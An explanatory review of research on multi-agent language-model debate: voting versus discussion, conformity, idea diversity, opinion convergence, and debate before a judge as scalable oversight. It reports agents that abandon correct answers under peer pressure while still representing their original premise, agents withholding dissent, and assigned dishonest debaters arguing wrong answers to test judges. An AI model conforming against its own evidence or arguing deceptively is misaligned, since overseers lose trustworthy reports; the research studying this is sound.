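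The proof's comparison with voting has a larger gap, because it assumes that the first vote is at most slightly more accurate than the average agent and that this difference becomes negligible in large groups. By the jury theorem, if agents are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority's lead over the average agent grows with the size of the group. The proof therefore supports the claim that debate can beat the average agent, but not that it beats the first vote.

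In experiments by Hu and colleagues, groups of seven copies of the same model judged statements and pairs of answers over up to ten rounds. Debate did better than the first vote in 15 of 22 comparisons, worse in six and equally well in one. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 0.8 to 4.1 points on all six sets of tasks, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 7.8 points on one set. Newer models have since overtaken all the models tested. For one set, the researchers also counted how many of the seven agents were right on each item. The counts varied widely at first, but by the second round most were zero or seven.

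Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that both theorems can hold. Debate is neutral when similar agents exchange answers on equal terms, and it corrects errors when some response is informative. Their system therefore has one agent answer alone and consult a peer only when the probabilities it assigned to its own words suggest doubt. It uses about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent. Whether it corrects errors still depends on how often a good response persuades a model that has the wrong answer.

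### Reconsidering without any peers

Hao and colleagues measured this directly with five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The copies answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects and disagreed on 1,048 of them. The researchers then had every copy reconsider its first answers to 1,040 of the disputed questions, separately under the three conditions in the lower rows of the table, giving 5,200 cases per condition.

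| Condition | Answers changed, disputed questions | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Majority vote, all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | – | 36.9% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Reconsidering alone | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Seeing answers and reasons | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

In the solo control, agents reconsidered their answers alone and changed more than a third of them. Of the agents that changed their answer after seeing their peers' answers, 55% also changed it in the solo control.

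Seeing peers' answers had an effect beyond that of being asked to reconsider. Of the 3,277 agents that kept their answer when they reconsidered alone, 960 (29.3%) switched to a peer's answer when they saw the answers without reasons. Of these, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. Another 487 agents changed their answer only after reading peers' reasons. The reasons did slightly more harm than good in this group, with 166 agents abandoning a correct answer and 146 correcting an error.

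Individual accuracy was 45.9% when models saw each other's answers and reasons, compared with 42.2% when they reconsidered alone. The exchange used 57% more tokens but left the majority vote's accuracy at 77.35%, because it corrected 107 wrong majorities and overturned the same number of right ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two votes runs from −0.59 to +0.59 percentage points, so a large benefit is unlikely in this setting.

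Individual accuracy can rise just because agents join the majority. Suppose five agents answer ten questions, with three agents right on each of six questions and two right on each of the other four. Their average accuracy is 52%, and their majority is right on 60% of the questions. If every agent then adopts the majority's answer, average accuracy rises to 60%, but the group's answers don't change.

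Corrections also need someone to supply the right answer. Of the 1,811 agents that were wrong at first and stuck to their answer when alone, 49% had no peer with the correct answer, and only 11% faced a majority that was right. Agents moved to an available correct answer more often than they moved away from one, at rates of 33% and 24% after Hao and colleagues adjusted for how many peers agreed with the agent's first answer.

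Another test varied how many of an agent's four peers had the right answer. Agents answered correctly in 5.6% of cases when no peer was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. A single correct peer among three wrong ones made little difference. In this test, GPT-4o behaved more like the agents in Choi and colleagues' model, which count answers, than those in Hu and colleagues' model, which recognise a good argument.

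Part of the gain from reconsidering alone may come from answering twice. The agents got a second chance only where their first answers had split, and a split can happen by chance on a question the model usually gets right. Even with randomness set to the minimum, pairs of identical requests produced different answers 22% of the time on a set of science questions. The wording of the second request also matters, since on those questions 16.7% of answers changed when the researchers told the model to reconsider, compared with 8.8% when they just asked it to answer again.

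These rates don't carry over to other models. On the main set of questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. When a single peer gave a plausible but wrong explanation, GPT-4o accepted the wrong answer 87% of the time, Qwen3-Plus 54% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 37%, though the researchers had picked these cases because GPT-4o seemed vulnerable. A solo control therefore has to use the same model and nearly the same wording as the debate. The result on majority votes comes from copies of one older model and a single exchange, so it can't rule out a benefit from longer debates or from groups of different models.

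### The supply of correct first answers

In October 2026, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, separated the two things that a useful debate needs. Someone has to propose the correct answer, and the group has to recognise it when the vote does not. They write the gain over the first vote as

Gain = H × R + N × I − V × L

- H is the share of questions on which at least one first answer is correct but the majority is wrong. They call this recoverable headroom. R is the fraction of these questions that the debate puts right.
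- N is the share on which no first answer is correct, and I is the fraction of these that the debate solves anyway.
- V is the share on which the first vote is right, and L is the fraction of these that the debate gets wrong.

When the first vote is usually right, a debate has many more correct answers to lose than to gain. Suppose the vote is right on 70 of 100 questions. On 15 others the majority outvotes a correct answer, and on the last 15 no model has one. If the debate recovers 40% of the outvoted answers and solves 10% of the questions that no model had right, it gains 6 questions from the first group and 1.5 from the second. If it also loses 5% of the questions that the vote had right, it loses 3.5, which leaves a net gain of 4. If it loses 12% of them instead, it does slightly worse than the vote.

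The same paper extends the counting model by giving extra weight to answers that stand up to checking. A correct minority answer wins if this extra weight exceeds its deficit in votes and in the model's initial preference. With one correct answer against three identical wrong ones, and no initial preference, the extra weight must be worth more than two votes. Without any extra weight, the extended model reduces to neutral counting, which Zhao and colleagues treat as a limiting case.

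They found both kinds of behaviour under the same protocol. Qwen2.5-3B, from 2024, showed no gain over the first vote, while the newer Qwen3-4B gained and kept its lead over several rounds. Yoa and colleagues write that the timing and structure of an exchange, not the agents themselves, determine whether it is neutral. The Qwen results suggest that the agents matter too. The gain also tended to be larger with more headroom, as the formula implies.

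Zhao and colleagues compared voting with debate, allowing each method 20 answers per question. A vote over 20 separate answers from Qwen3-4B averaged 71.6% across eight sets of questions, and debate among four copies of the model averaged 74.8%. Most of this difference comes from one set of 60 questions about morality, on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. On the other seven sets, debate led by an average of 0.8 points, though it scored slightly lower than the vote on a set of competition-level math problems.

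To get more correct answers at the start, the researchers made many variants of one model by adding small random changes to its weights. They then chose four that together could correctly answer as many practice questions as possible, rather than the four with the best individual scores. This improved average accuracy for both Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. On the morality questions, one version of the method raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50% to 63%. Both models are much smaller than today's leading systems, which may find more correct answers at the start and leave less room for improvement.

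### What an agent that gives way still represents

A vote taken after debate counts agents that were convinced the same as agents that joined the majority without being convinced. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for a difference between the two inside the models. Their questions take two steps. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to identify Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions, and then answer Madrid. After the model answers correctly, three scripted peers give the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and a moderator asks the model to answer again.

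At that moment, Ni and Zou apply a technique called the Jacobian lens, which translates activity in the model's middle layers into a ranking of the words the model is inclined to produce. They check whether "Spain" is in the top 100, and do the same for an unrelated country. The score is the difference between the two rates, so a score of 0 means the model represents Spain no more often than the unrelated country.

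| Model | Gave in to three peers | Score among those that gave in | Score with the first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, agents that had switched to the majority's answer still represented the premise behind their original answer. For the results in the last column, the model no longer had access to its first answer, so it must have derived the premise again from the question.

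The words "Sagrada Familia" may automatically call up Spain in a model that doesn't believe the answer is Madrid and accepts Rome for some other reason. Ni and Zou say that they measure a premise, not a belief. In an exploratory test, they strengthened the internal signal for the original premise, which brought back the original answer in the two Qwen models but not in Gemma. The experiment therefore shows that agreement at the end of a debate needn't mean that the agents have changed their reasoning, but it doesn't show what they would say if the pressure disappeared. Mansuri and colleagues found that several newer models give the same answer in public and in private. This is compatible with Ni and Zou's result, because a private answer is also something the model states.

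Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 89% of questions when it couldn't see its own earlier answer, compared with 8% when it could. Designers who run an independent round may therefore want to keep each agent's own answer visible to it during the discussion. The four models here are small (4 to 27 billion parameters), though three are recent.

Newer models may also hold their positions more firmly. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, set up debates on opinion questions among recent models, including three versions of GPT-5.6. Agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when told to be friendly and in 10% to 19% when told to be hostile, but the last option an agent chose was the same as its first in 92% to 97% of comparisons. If models were equally steady on factual questions, later rounds would seldom change the vote for better or worse. But Qian's questions had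 no correct answer, which gives an agent less reason to change its answer.

### Deliberation among forecasting models

The test with the strongest models is *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, from December 2025. Groups of three models forecast the answers to 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament, before and after a single exchange. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, which newer versions have since replaced. Others had three copies of one of these models. The researchers prepared three pieces of background information for each question. They either gave all three to every agent or gave each agent a different one.

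They scored the group's median forecast by log loss (lower is better), which is the negative logarithm of the probability the group gave to what happened.

| Group | Information | First forecasts | After the exchange | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Different models | shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Same model | divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |
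| Same model | shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |

Groups of different models improved by about 0.02 in both conditions, and groups of copies became slightly worse. One of the improvements, from 0.501 to 0.481, means that the typical probability given to the true outcome rose from about 61% to 62%. It is the only statistically significant change of the four, and it would not be significant after a standard correction for running four tests.

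The experiment can't show whether models benefit from pooling information. Agents given all three pieces of information made first forecasts that were not measurably more accurate than those of agents given none, so sharing it was unlikely to help. The summaries may have left out whatever was useful in the original discussions.

There was also no solo control, so some of the improvement might have come from making a second attempt. The groups of copies count against this, because they also made a second attempt and did not improve. A more likely explanation is that a different model sometimes detects something that copies of the same model all miss. The mixed groups had this advantage before any exchange. Their first forecasts had a log loss 0.024 to 0.042 lower than those of the groups of copies, a difference at least as large as the exchange made.

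## Idea generation and questions without a right answer

Most of the experiments so far score a group by whether its answer is right, but some questions have no right answer. Suppose the bridge closes for repairs and the town asks A, B and C how people should cross the river in the meantime. One suggests a ferry, another a temporary footbridge, and the third free buses to the next crossing. None of these is correct in the way "late" can be, and a vote would discard two ideas the town might want to keep.

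Researchers can't score accuracy when a question has no right answer, so they use other measures. Studies of idea generation usually count the distinct ideas. An organisation that will carry out only one idea cares more about the quality of the best one. On moral and political questions, researchers measure how far apart the participants' views are.

### Brainstorming groups and pooled individuals

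Alex Osborn popularized brainstorming in the 1950s. He told participants to aim for many ideas, welcome wild ones, build on each other's suggestions and avoid criticism. He claimed that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

Psychologists test idea generation by comparing a real group with the same number of people working alone. The researcher pools the ideas of those who worked alone, counting repeated ideas once. Psychologists call these people a nominal group, though they never meet, unlike participants in the nominal group technique. Taylor, Berry and Block ran the first such test in 1958, with four people per group and 12 minutes per session. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real groups.

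*Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments of this kind. In 18 of them, people working alone produced more ideas, once pooled, than real groups did. The other four, which all used groups of two, found no difference. A meta-analysis, *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Mullen, Johnson and Salas, 1991), found that real groups fell further behind when they were large, when an experimenter was in the room, and when people spoke their ideas instead of writing them down.

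Pooled individuals scored higher in all six studies that added up the quality ratings of every idea, but that total mostly reflects the number of ideas. Average quality, originality and the number of good ideas showed no consistent pattern.

### Waiting for a turn

Diehl and Stroebe tested three explanations for the loss. Group members may put in less effort because nobody can tell who contributed what (free riding). They may fear what others will think (evaluation apprehension). Or they may lose ideas because only one person can speak at a time (production blocking).

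Free riding explained little of the gap between groups that talked and people who worked alone. High school students produced more ideas when they expected to be assessed personally than when they expected the researchers to pool their ideas. But even with personal assessment, real groups of four averaged 32 ideas, while four people working alone averaged 84 between them.

People working alone clearly produced fewer ideas when they feared judgment. On one topic, they averaged 63 ideas in private and between 31 and 37 when they thought judges or fellow students would assess them. If members of real groups already feel this fear, adding outside judges should affect them less than it affects individuals. A further experiment found no significant difference in the effect of judges on groups and individuals, but the experiment was small.

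In the last experiment, participants were in separate rooms with lights that showed when someone else was speaking. In two of the conditions, they had to wait until all the lights were off before they could speak.

| Condition | Different ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Ordinary group | 56 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing each other | 38 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, not hearing each other | 46 |
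| Separate rooms, speaking at any time, not hearing each other | 103 |
| Working alone, no lights | 106 |

Each condition had only three sets of four people, but the effect was large. Taking turns more than halved the number of ideas even when participants could not hear each other, so distraction by other people's ideas can't be the main cause. Lack of time can't be the main cause either, because people talked for only 73% of the time in ordinary group sessions. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in short-term memory, so having to wait stops them from developing new ones. *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking* (1992), an experiment with 171 students in groups of three, also found that less blocking led to more ideas and that outside evaluation had no significant effect.

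Groups can reduce blocking, for example by writing ideas down. But in a later review, Stroebe and Diehl concluded that even the most successful methods had only brought group members up to the level they would have reached alone.

### The best idea

Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2009), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, point out that a company would rather have 20 bad ideas and one outstanding one than 21 merely good ones. On their account, the quality of the idea a group chooses depends on how many ideas it has, their average quality, how much that quality varies, and how well the group can recognise the best one.

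If quality follows a normal distribution, a simple formula shows how these factors combine:

Expected quality of the chosen idea = mean + r × standard deviation × Eₙ

Here r is the correlation between the group's ratings and true quality, and Eₙ is the expected highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.04 for 30. Suppose ideas average 5 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 1. A group that always recognises its best idea (r = 1) can expect its chosen idea to score 6.5 if it has 10 to choose from and 7.0 if it has 30. With a standard deviation of 1.5, it can expect 7.3 from 10 ideas. But if the standard deviation is 1 and r is only 0.3, the group can expect about 5.5 from 10 ideas and 5.6 from 30, so the extra ideas add little.

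Girotra and colleagues compared teams of four that worked together throughout with a hybrid process, in which four people first worked alone and then met for a shorter time. Dozens of people rated each idea online, and a separate survey asked consumers whether they would buy a product based on it. The hybrid process produced about three times as many ideas per unit of time. Its average and best ideas were both better, and its groups were better at identifying their best ideas, though both kinds of group did this poorly. Members of teams that worked together throughout built on each other's ideas more often, as Osborn recommended, but ideas that built on an earlier one were worse on average.

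The hybrid process's advantage in producing the best ideas may not be reliable. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From*, an earlier report on this research found the opposite, with teams significantly outperforming the hybrid process when both had the same amount of time. The finding that people generate more ideas when they work separately has much broader support.

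### What carries over to software agents

The main cause of the loss in human groups has no obvious equivalent in software. Even in a sequential exchange, a language model doesn't think between turns, so it has no half-formed ideas to forget. When its turn comes, its prompt contains the discussion so far.

Free riding also seems unlikely, because a model has no effort to save, though an instruction to be brief could have a similar effect. Fear of judgment has a closer parallel in models. Mansuri and colleagues found that agents withheld dissent more often when told that their team valued agreement.

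Reading each other's ideas may also make agents' ideas less varied. Diehl and Stroebe found no significant effect of hearing other people's ideas, but they counted different ideas without measuring how much they differed, so ten kinds of ferry could count as ten ideas. Brainstorming research is therefore weak evidence for an independent round among agents, and stronger evidence has to come from experiments on agents.

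### Research proposals from groups of agents

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (April 2026), Chen, Tong and colleagues tested how the design of a discussion affects the variety of ideas. Each group of agents, usually three copies of DeepSeek-V3, discussed a machine learning topic for several rounds and then wrote one research proposal. The researchers ran 50 sessions on each of 20 topics for every design.

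They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different proposals a set contains. A program measures the similarity of every pair of proposals, puts the results in a matrix and divides it by the number of proposals. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of that matrix, then

Vendi score = exp(−sum of λᵢ × log λᵢ)

Four identical proposals score 1, and four with nothing in common score 4. Two pairs of identical proposals, with nothing in common between the pairs, have eigenvalues of ½, ½, 0 and 0, which gives a score of 2. When five doctoral students compared sets of proposals, the score agreed with their majority view in 87% of cases. The score measures how much the results of separate sessions differ, not how many ideas come up within one session.

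Chen and colleagues first varied the agents' roles. Across all topics, groups of first-year doctoral students scored 8.08 for variety, while groups of an AI researcher, a biologist and a medical researcher scored 4.65, or 42% less. A model that judged quality rated the experts' proposals slightly higher overall (8.50 out of 10, against 7.88) but rated the students' proposals as easier to carry out. The researchers attribute the experts' lower variety to authority. But groups with an explicit senior leader scored 6.93, the second highest of the five designs, and groups without distinct roles scored only 5.57.

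Another comparison is more directly relevant to independent rounds. In one design, agents wrote separately in the first round and then discussed their contributions. In the other, they could see the whole conversation from the start. The scores below are averages within topics, so they are lower than the scores across all topics.

| Agents | Separate first round | Everything visible from the start |
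|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 as senior researchers | 2.67 | 3.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as doctoral students | 2.20 | 2.24 |
| GPT-5.1 as experts from different fields | 2.53 | 2.82 |

Groups with a separate first round produced less varied proposals in two of the three comparisons, though the small difference for the doctoral students could be chance. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that designs preserving independence consistently increase variety. With GPT-5.1, a separate first round did beat what the paper calls its standard discussion (1.66). The main text also shows that groups with a separate first round began with more varied contributions than standard groups. That variety may have disappeared during the later rounds of open discussion, before anyone wrote the proposal. The design with the separate round also kept the leader out of the middle rounds, so the two designs differed in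 more than the first round.

The paper's figures are also inconsistent. For DeepSeek-V3 groups without distinct roles in a standard discussion, one comparison implies a within-topic score of 1.66, but the tests of group size and temperature give 3.09. Student groups scored 2.75, so whether they were more or less varied than groups without roles depends on which figure is right.

Using different models seemed to help more than changing the protocol. Student groups that combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.40, compared with 2.75 for DeepSeek-V3 alone, and were more varied on 19 of the 20 topics, but there was no such gain for student groups in a smaller run on five topics. Larger groups added little variety, with the score rising from 3.09 for three agents to 3.32 for seven.

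All these comparisons are between groups that talk, so they can't show how much variety agents lose by talking. That requires a solo control.

### Political discussions with a solo control

Fadel and colleagues ran such controls in a November 2026 study of opinions on abortion, climate policy, immigration, and whether a country should move to the left or right. Each discussion had 25 agents, all running the same small model (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-7B). Agents had roles such as nurse, accountant or retiree. Twelve agents began on each side of the question and one began neutral. The researchers told 13 of the 25 agents in the prompt that, like people, they had a confirmation bias.

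In the first round, every agent argued for its assigned view without reading the others. In each of the next nine rounds, all agents wrote simultaneously after reading their own previous message and those of either every other agent or about six or seven others, arranged in one of two network patterns. In the solo control, each agent saw only its own previous message. The group and solo runs shared the same first round, so any later difference came from reading peers or from chance.

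A separate model placed each message on a seven-point scale from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). Its label matched a human reader's for 62% of sampled messages and was within one step for 93%. Spread here is the variance of the positions, which is 0 if all agents agree and 1 if half are at each extreme.

| Condition | Variance in round 1 | Variance in round 10 | Average loss per run |
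|---|---|---|---|
| Solo control | 0.573 | 0.324 | 44% |
| Small-world network (six contacts on average) | 0.573 | 0.165 | 70% |
| Two-community network (six to seven contacts on average) | 0.573 | 0.097 | 82% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.573 | 0.075 | 86% |

Groups ended less varied than the same agents working alone in 98 of 108 runs, but agents lost 44% of their variance even without discussion. Part of that loss may come from the prompts, because only the first prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned view.

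Agents in groups became more extreme on average, while solo agents became more moderate. In 53 of the 108 runs, every agent that still held a position ended on the same side, and in 21 of these, all 25 agents ended at the same extreme. If agents had simply averaged their views, a balanced group would have ended near neutral.

The network patterns differed in how often runs ended this way, but none prevented it. The two sparse networks had similar numbers of contacts but different results, so the number of contacts can't fully explain the differences.

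Fadel and colleagues advise designers to collect judgments before agents interact, because 62% to 69% of the groups' total loss of variety had occurred by the second round. But solo agents had lost nearly as much by then. When every agent read all the others' answers, the variance after the first exchange works out at about 0.26, compared with 0.315 for solo agents. By the end, it was 0.075, compared with 0.324. Only about a fifth of the loss from reading peers occurred in the first exchange. The advice still makes sense because the first answers are the most varied, but these figures suggest that a short discussion removes much less variety than a long one.

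### Three remedies

The researchers then tried three changes to the procedure:

- With **Private Anchor**, each agent writes a private reply that no other agent sees, followed by a public one. The prompt tells it how much to rely on its own view, and this weight rises when several of its contacts have moved the same way without giving a reason.
- **Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate** removes names, merges near-identical arguments and brings back arguments from a side that has almost vanished. Each agent answers twice, once with each side's arguments first. Its position changes only if both answers move it in the same direction, and then only by the smaller amount. Agents that have not moved for two rounds also receive an argument for the opposite side.
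- **Role-Grounding Reasoning** has each agent begin with an everyday concern of its role and reason from it. Agreement with others does not count as a reason.

| Procedure | Final variance | Runs with more variance than without a remedy | Runs classed as ending on one side | Average round in which variance halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.113 | – | 53 of 108 | 2.8 |
| Private Anchor (public replies) | 0.179 | 65 of 108 | 46 of 108 | 3.9 |
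| Order-balanced debate | 0.226 | 84 of 108 | 5 of 108 | 4.0 |
| Role grounding | 0.187 | 74 of 108 | 47 of 108 | 3.6 |

Fadel and colleagues conclude that the remedies mostly delayed the loss by about one round. The variance still halved in 84 to 91 of the 108 runs, compared with 105 without a remedy. However, solo agents kept only slightly more than half of their variance, so even a remedy that completely removed the influence of peers would barely prevent halving.

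Groups lost 0.212 more variance than the solo control, and this excess is a fairer baseline for judging each remedy. Order-balanced debate recovered about half of it, while Private Anchor and role grounding each recovered about a third. The gain from order-balanced debate was as large in round 10 as in round 2, but the other two gains shrank. "Delay" therefore describes Private Anchor and role grounding better than it describes order-balanced debate.

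But order-balanced debate also makes it harder for an agent to change its position for any reason. The researchers did not measure the quality of the arguments, so we can't tell whether agents resisted only weak arguments or good ones too.

### When agreement is a failure

Fadel and colleagues treat convergence on these topics as a loss because the questions have no correct answer, but this reasoning is too broad. People sometimes change their minds about immigration because they hear a good argument, and political views often rest on factual claims that can be wrong. Chen and colleagues even group policy with physics as fields where low variety is appropriate.

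Whether agreement is a failure depends partly on what the group is for. Suppose the town uses agents to predict what residents think of a toll on the temporary ferry. If the agents talk until they agree, the prediction is misleading even if every argument was sound, because the residents have not had that discussion. Agreement is also a problem if the agents are meant to check a decision independently, since 25 agents who have persuaded each other are no longer 25 separate checks. But if the agents have to recommend one ferry timetable, agreement reached through good reasons is a success.

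It is harder to tell whether the agents agreed because of the reasons given. A good argument should have roughly the same effect whether an agent reads it first or last, and whether one agent makes it or ten repeat it. In the Reddit disputes, however, speaking order alone changed many verdicts. Order-balanced debate checks for this by rejecting changes that depend on the order of the arguments.

Repeating a discussion with different starting conditions can also help. Fadel and colleagues ran each combination of model, topic and network three times, varying which agents held which views. All three runs ended in the same broad category, such as full consensus or a surviving minority, in only 8 of 36 combinations. If the stronger arguments usually decided the outcome, the results would probably have been more consistent. So many groups may also have ended on one side because they drifted toward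 the model's political leaning, which the study didn't test.

These results come from small, older models. In Qian's debates on opinion questions, recent models rarely switched from their first choice, so they may keep more of their initial spread of opinions. But an agent can also keep its position by ignoring good arguments, so this may not be an improvement. To test for this, researchers could give one group of agents strong arguments for a position and another group the same number of weak ones, then compare how many agents in each group switch positions.

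## Debate before a judge

A debater with an assigned side must argue for it, whereas an agent in a group discussion can keep its view, adopt someone else's or settle for something in between. Suppose the town wants to know whether the bridge repair will finish by the end of June. It tells A to argue for "late" and B to argue for "on time", whatever they believe, and a judge who knows little about construction picks one of the two answers. Neither debater can copy the other or give way to a majority, so the rules guarantee a disagreement, which could easily disappear in a group discussion.

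A debate can improve on the judge's own opinion only through what the debaters tell the judge, especially in rebuttal. Debaters compete to win, so each has a reason to find the weakest point in the other's case and explain it. The independence of their first answers therefore matters much less than it does in a vote. What each debater knows about the other's argument when it speaks, and what it has to commit to beforehand, matter more.

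In the full proposal by Irving and colleagues, both debaters choose their own answers, which may be the same, and compete to give the judge the most useful true information. Experimenters, however, usually assign the sides so that one debater defends the wrong answer and they can test whether the judge notices.

### What an opponent adds

Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares the two on nine sets of questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the adviser or debaters, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones. When the researchers chose which answer each adviser or debater defended, judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy.

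The study also covered cases where the adviser, or one of the debaters, defended the answer it would itself have given. Judges who heard only the adviser were about equally likely to accept that answer whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against it, judges rejected wrong answers much more often but also accepted slightly fewer right ones.

Debate did less well when compared with a judge answering alone. It helped when the debaters could quote from an article the judge couldn't see, but it had little or no benefit on other questions. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, debate lowered the judge's accuracy on questions without an article or image.

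Those models are now old, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports similar differences between judges in 2026. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements about subjects such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. People who read a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6% correct, while people who questioned a single adviser fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate readers started lower, so they had more room to improve, but they also finished well ahead.

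Among model judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was just short of statistical significance. These models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate had less room to help. The same paper cites a finding by Elasky and colleagues that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

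### Why a reply can say more than a statement

If an opponent does know something useful, the designer can let it hear the first speaker before responding, or have both speak at once. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001), an economics paper, showed that hearing the first speaker can make the second speaker's statement more informative, even if both sides have the same kind of evidence.

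In a bridge version of their example, five equally important inspection reports, numbered 1 to 5, each support either "late" or "on time", and the judge wants to side with the majority. A and B know the contents of all five, but the judge has time to hear only two. A debater can cite only reports that support its own side and can't lie about them.

There are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of reports. Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rules that lead the judge to the wrong answer in the fewest of them. When A speaks first and B replies, one of the best rules is:

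| Report that A cites | Reports with which B can win |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

If B can't cite one of the listed reports, A wins. Suppose reports 1, 4 and 5 support "late". If A cites report 5, B needs report 1 or 4 to win, but neither supports B, so A correctly wins. If only reports 1 and 3 support "late", B can answer report 1 with report 2 and report 3 with report 4, so B correctly wins whichever one A cites.

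The rule works because the judge can also learn from the replies a debater doesn't make. If A cites report 5 and B answers with report 2, the judge learns that reports 1 and 4, which nobody has cited, also support A. The rule still gives the wrong result for three combinations of reports. A wins wrongly when only reports 1 and 2, or only reports 3 and 4, support "late", and loses wrongly when only reports 1, 3 and 5 do.

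In a simultaneous debate, B doesn't know which report it has to answer. One of the best rules arranges the reports in a circle and lets B win if its report is next to A's. In ten of the 32 combinations, each side then has to guess which report the other will cite, and both are equally likely to win, so the rule produces five errors on average.

Simultaneous debate leads to more errors than hearing from A alone. If only A speaks and must cite either two of reports 1, 2 and 3 or both of reports 4 and 5, the judge makes four errors. The judge would make ten if A could cite any two reports.

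| Procedure | Fewest possible errors in 32 combinations |
|---|---|
| A speaks, then B replies | 3 |
| A cites two reports, B is silent | 4 |
| A and B each cite one report at the same time | 5 |

Under the best rule for replies, the strength of an argument depends on what it answers. Neither report 1 nor report 3 defeats the other as a reply, so whichever of them A cites first wins against the other. Although the reports are equally important, Glazer and Rubinstein think that people may have good reason to treat arguments in a similar way. They asked 58 students to imagine a dispute over which of two television channels was better. An opponent had cited an expert's verdict on Tuesday's programmes, and the students could answer with Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% thought Wednesday's was the stronger reply. Skipping Wednesday may suggest that Wednesday's verdict favours the other side.

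Replying is an advantage only if the judge knows how to interpret the replies. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a more natural way to play the same game, in which A cites the first report that supports its side and B cites the next one that supports its own. The judge infers that any report a debater skipped supports the other side. The judge then makes seven errors, more than in the best simultaneous debate. Unlike in the game, real debaters can also lie, and their arguments vary in strength.

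A small change to the rules removes every error. A names three reports that it says support "late", and B wins by showing that one of them doesn't. If at least three reports support "late", A can name three that do, and B cannot win. If fewer do, at least one of A's three claims must be false, and B can show the judge that report. The judge still sees only one report, but A now has to name all three before B chooses which one to test.

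### Committing to an answer in advance

Irving and colleagues measured the value of such a commitment in a small 2018 experiment. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit that the judge couldn't see. One had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time, four or six in total. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels.

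In one version, the dishonest program had to name its digit before either program revealed a pixel, and the judge then decided which of the two named digits fitted the pixels better. In the other, it didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge's best guess among all ten digits was wrong, so it could start by making a 4 look like a 9 and switch to a 7 if the revealed pixels looked more like one.

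| Pixels shown | Who goes first | Honest side wins, no commitment | Honest side wins, with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | honest | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| Four | dishonest | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| Four | average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| Six | honest | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| Six | dishonest | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| Six | average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With six random pixels and no debate, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits. Debate raised this to 74.4% without commitment and to 88.9% with it. The increase from 59.4% to 74.4% better measures what the debaters' choice of pixels adds, because the judge chooses among ten digits in both cases. Commitment makes lying harder, but it also makes judging easier because it leaves only two digits to choose between. With four pixels, the judge scored 48.2% without debate, and commitment added more than twice as much accuracy as debate alone.

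Irving and colleagues attribute the result to the number of lies the honest program has to rule out. If the lie can change, the honest program must choose pixels that count against all nine wrong digits, but once the lie is fixed, the program can use every pixel to show that the picture isn't, say, a 9.

Commitment also made the order of play less important. With six pixels and no commitment, the honest program's win rate was 14.1 percentage points higher when it went second, because it could respond to the other side's last pixel. With commitment, this advantage fell to 3.0 points. With four pixels, it fell from 17.4 to 2.9 points.

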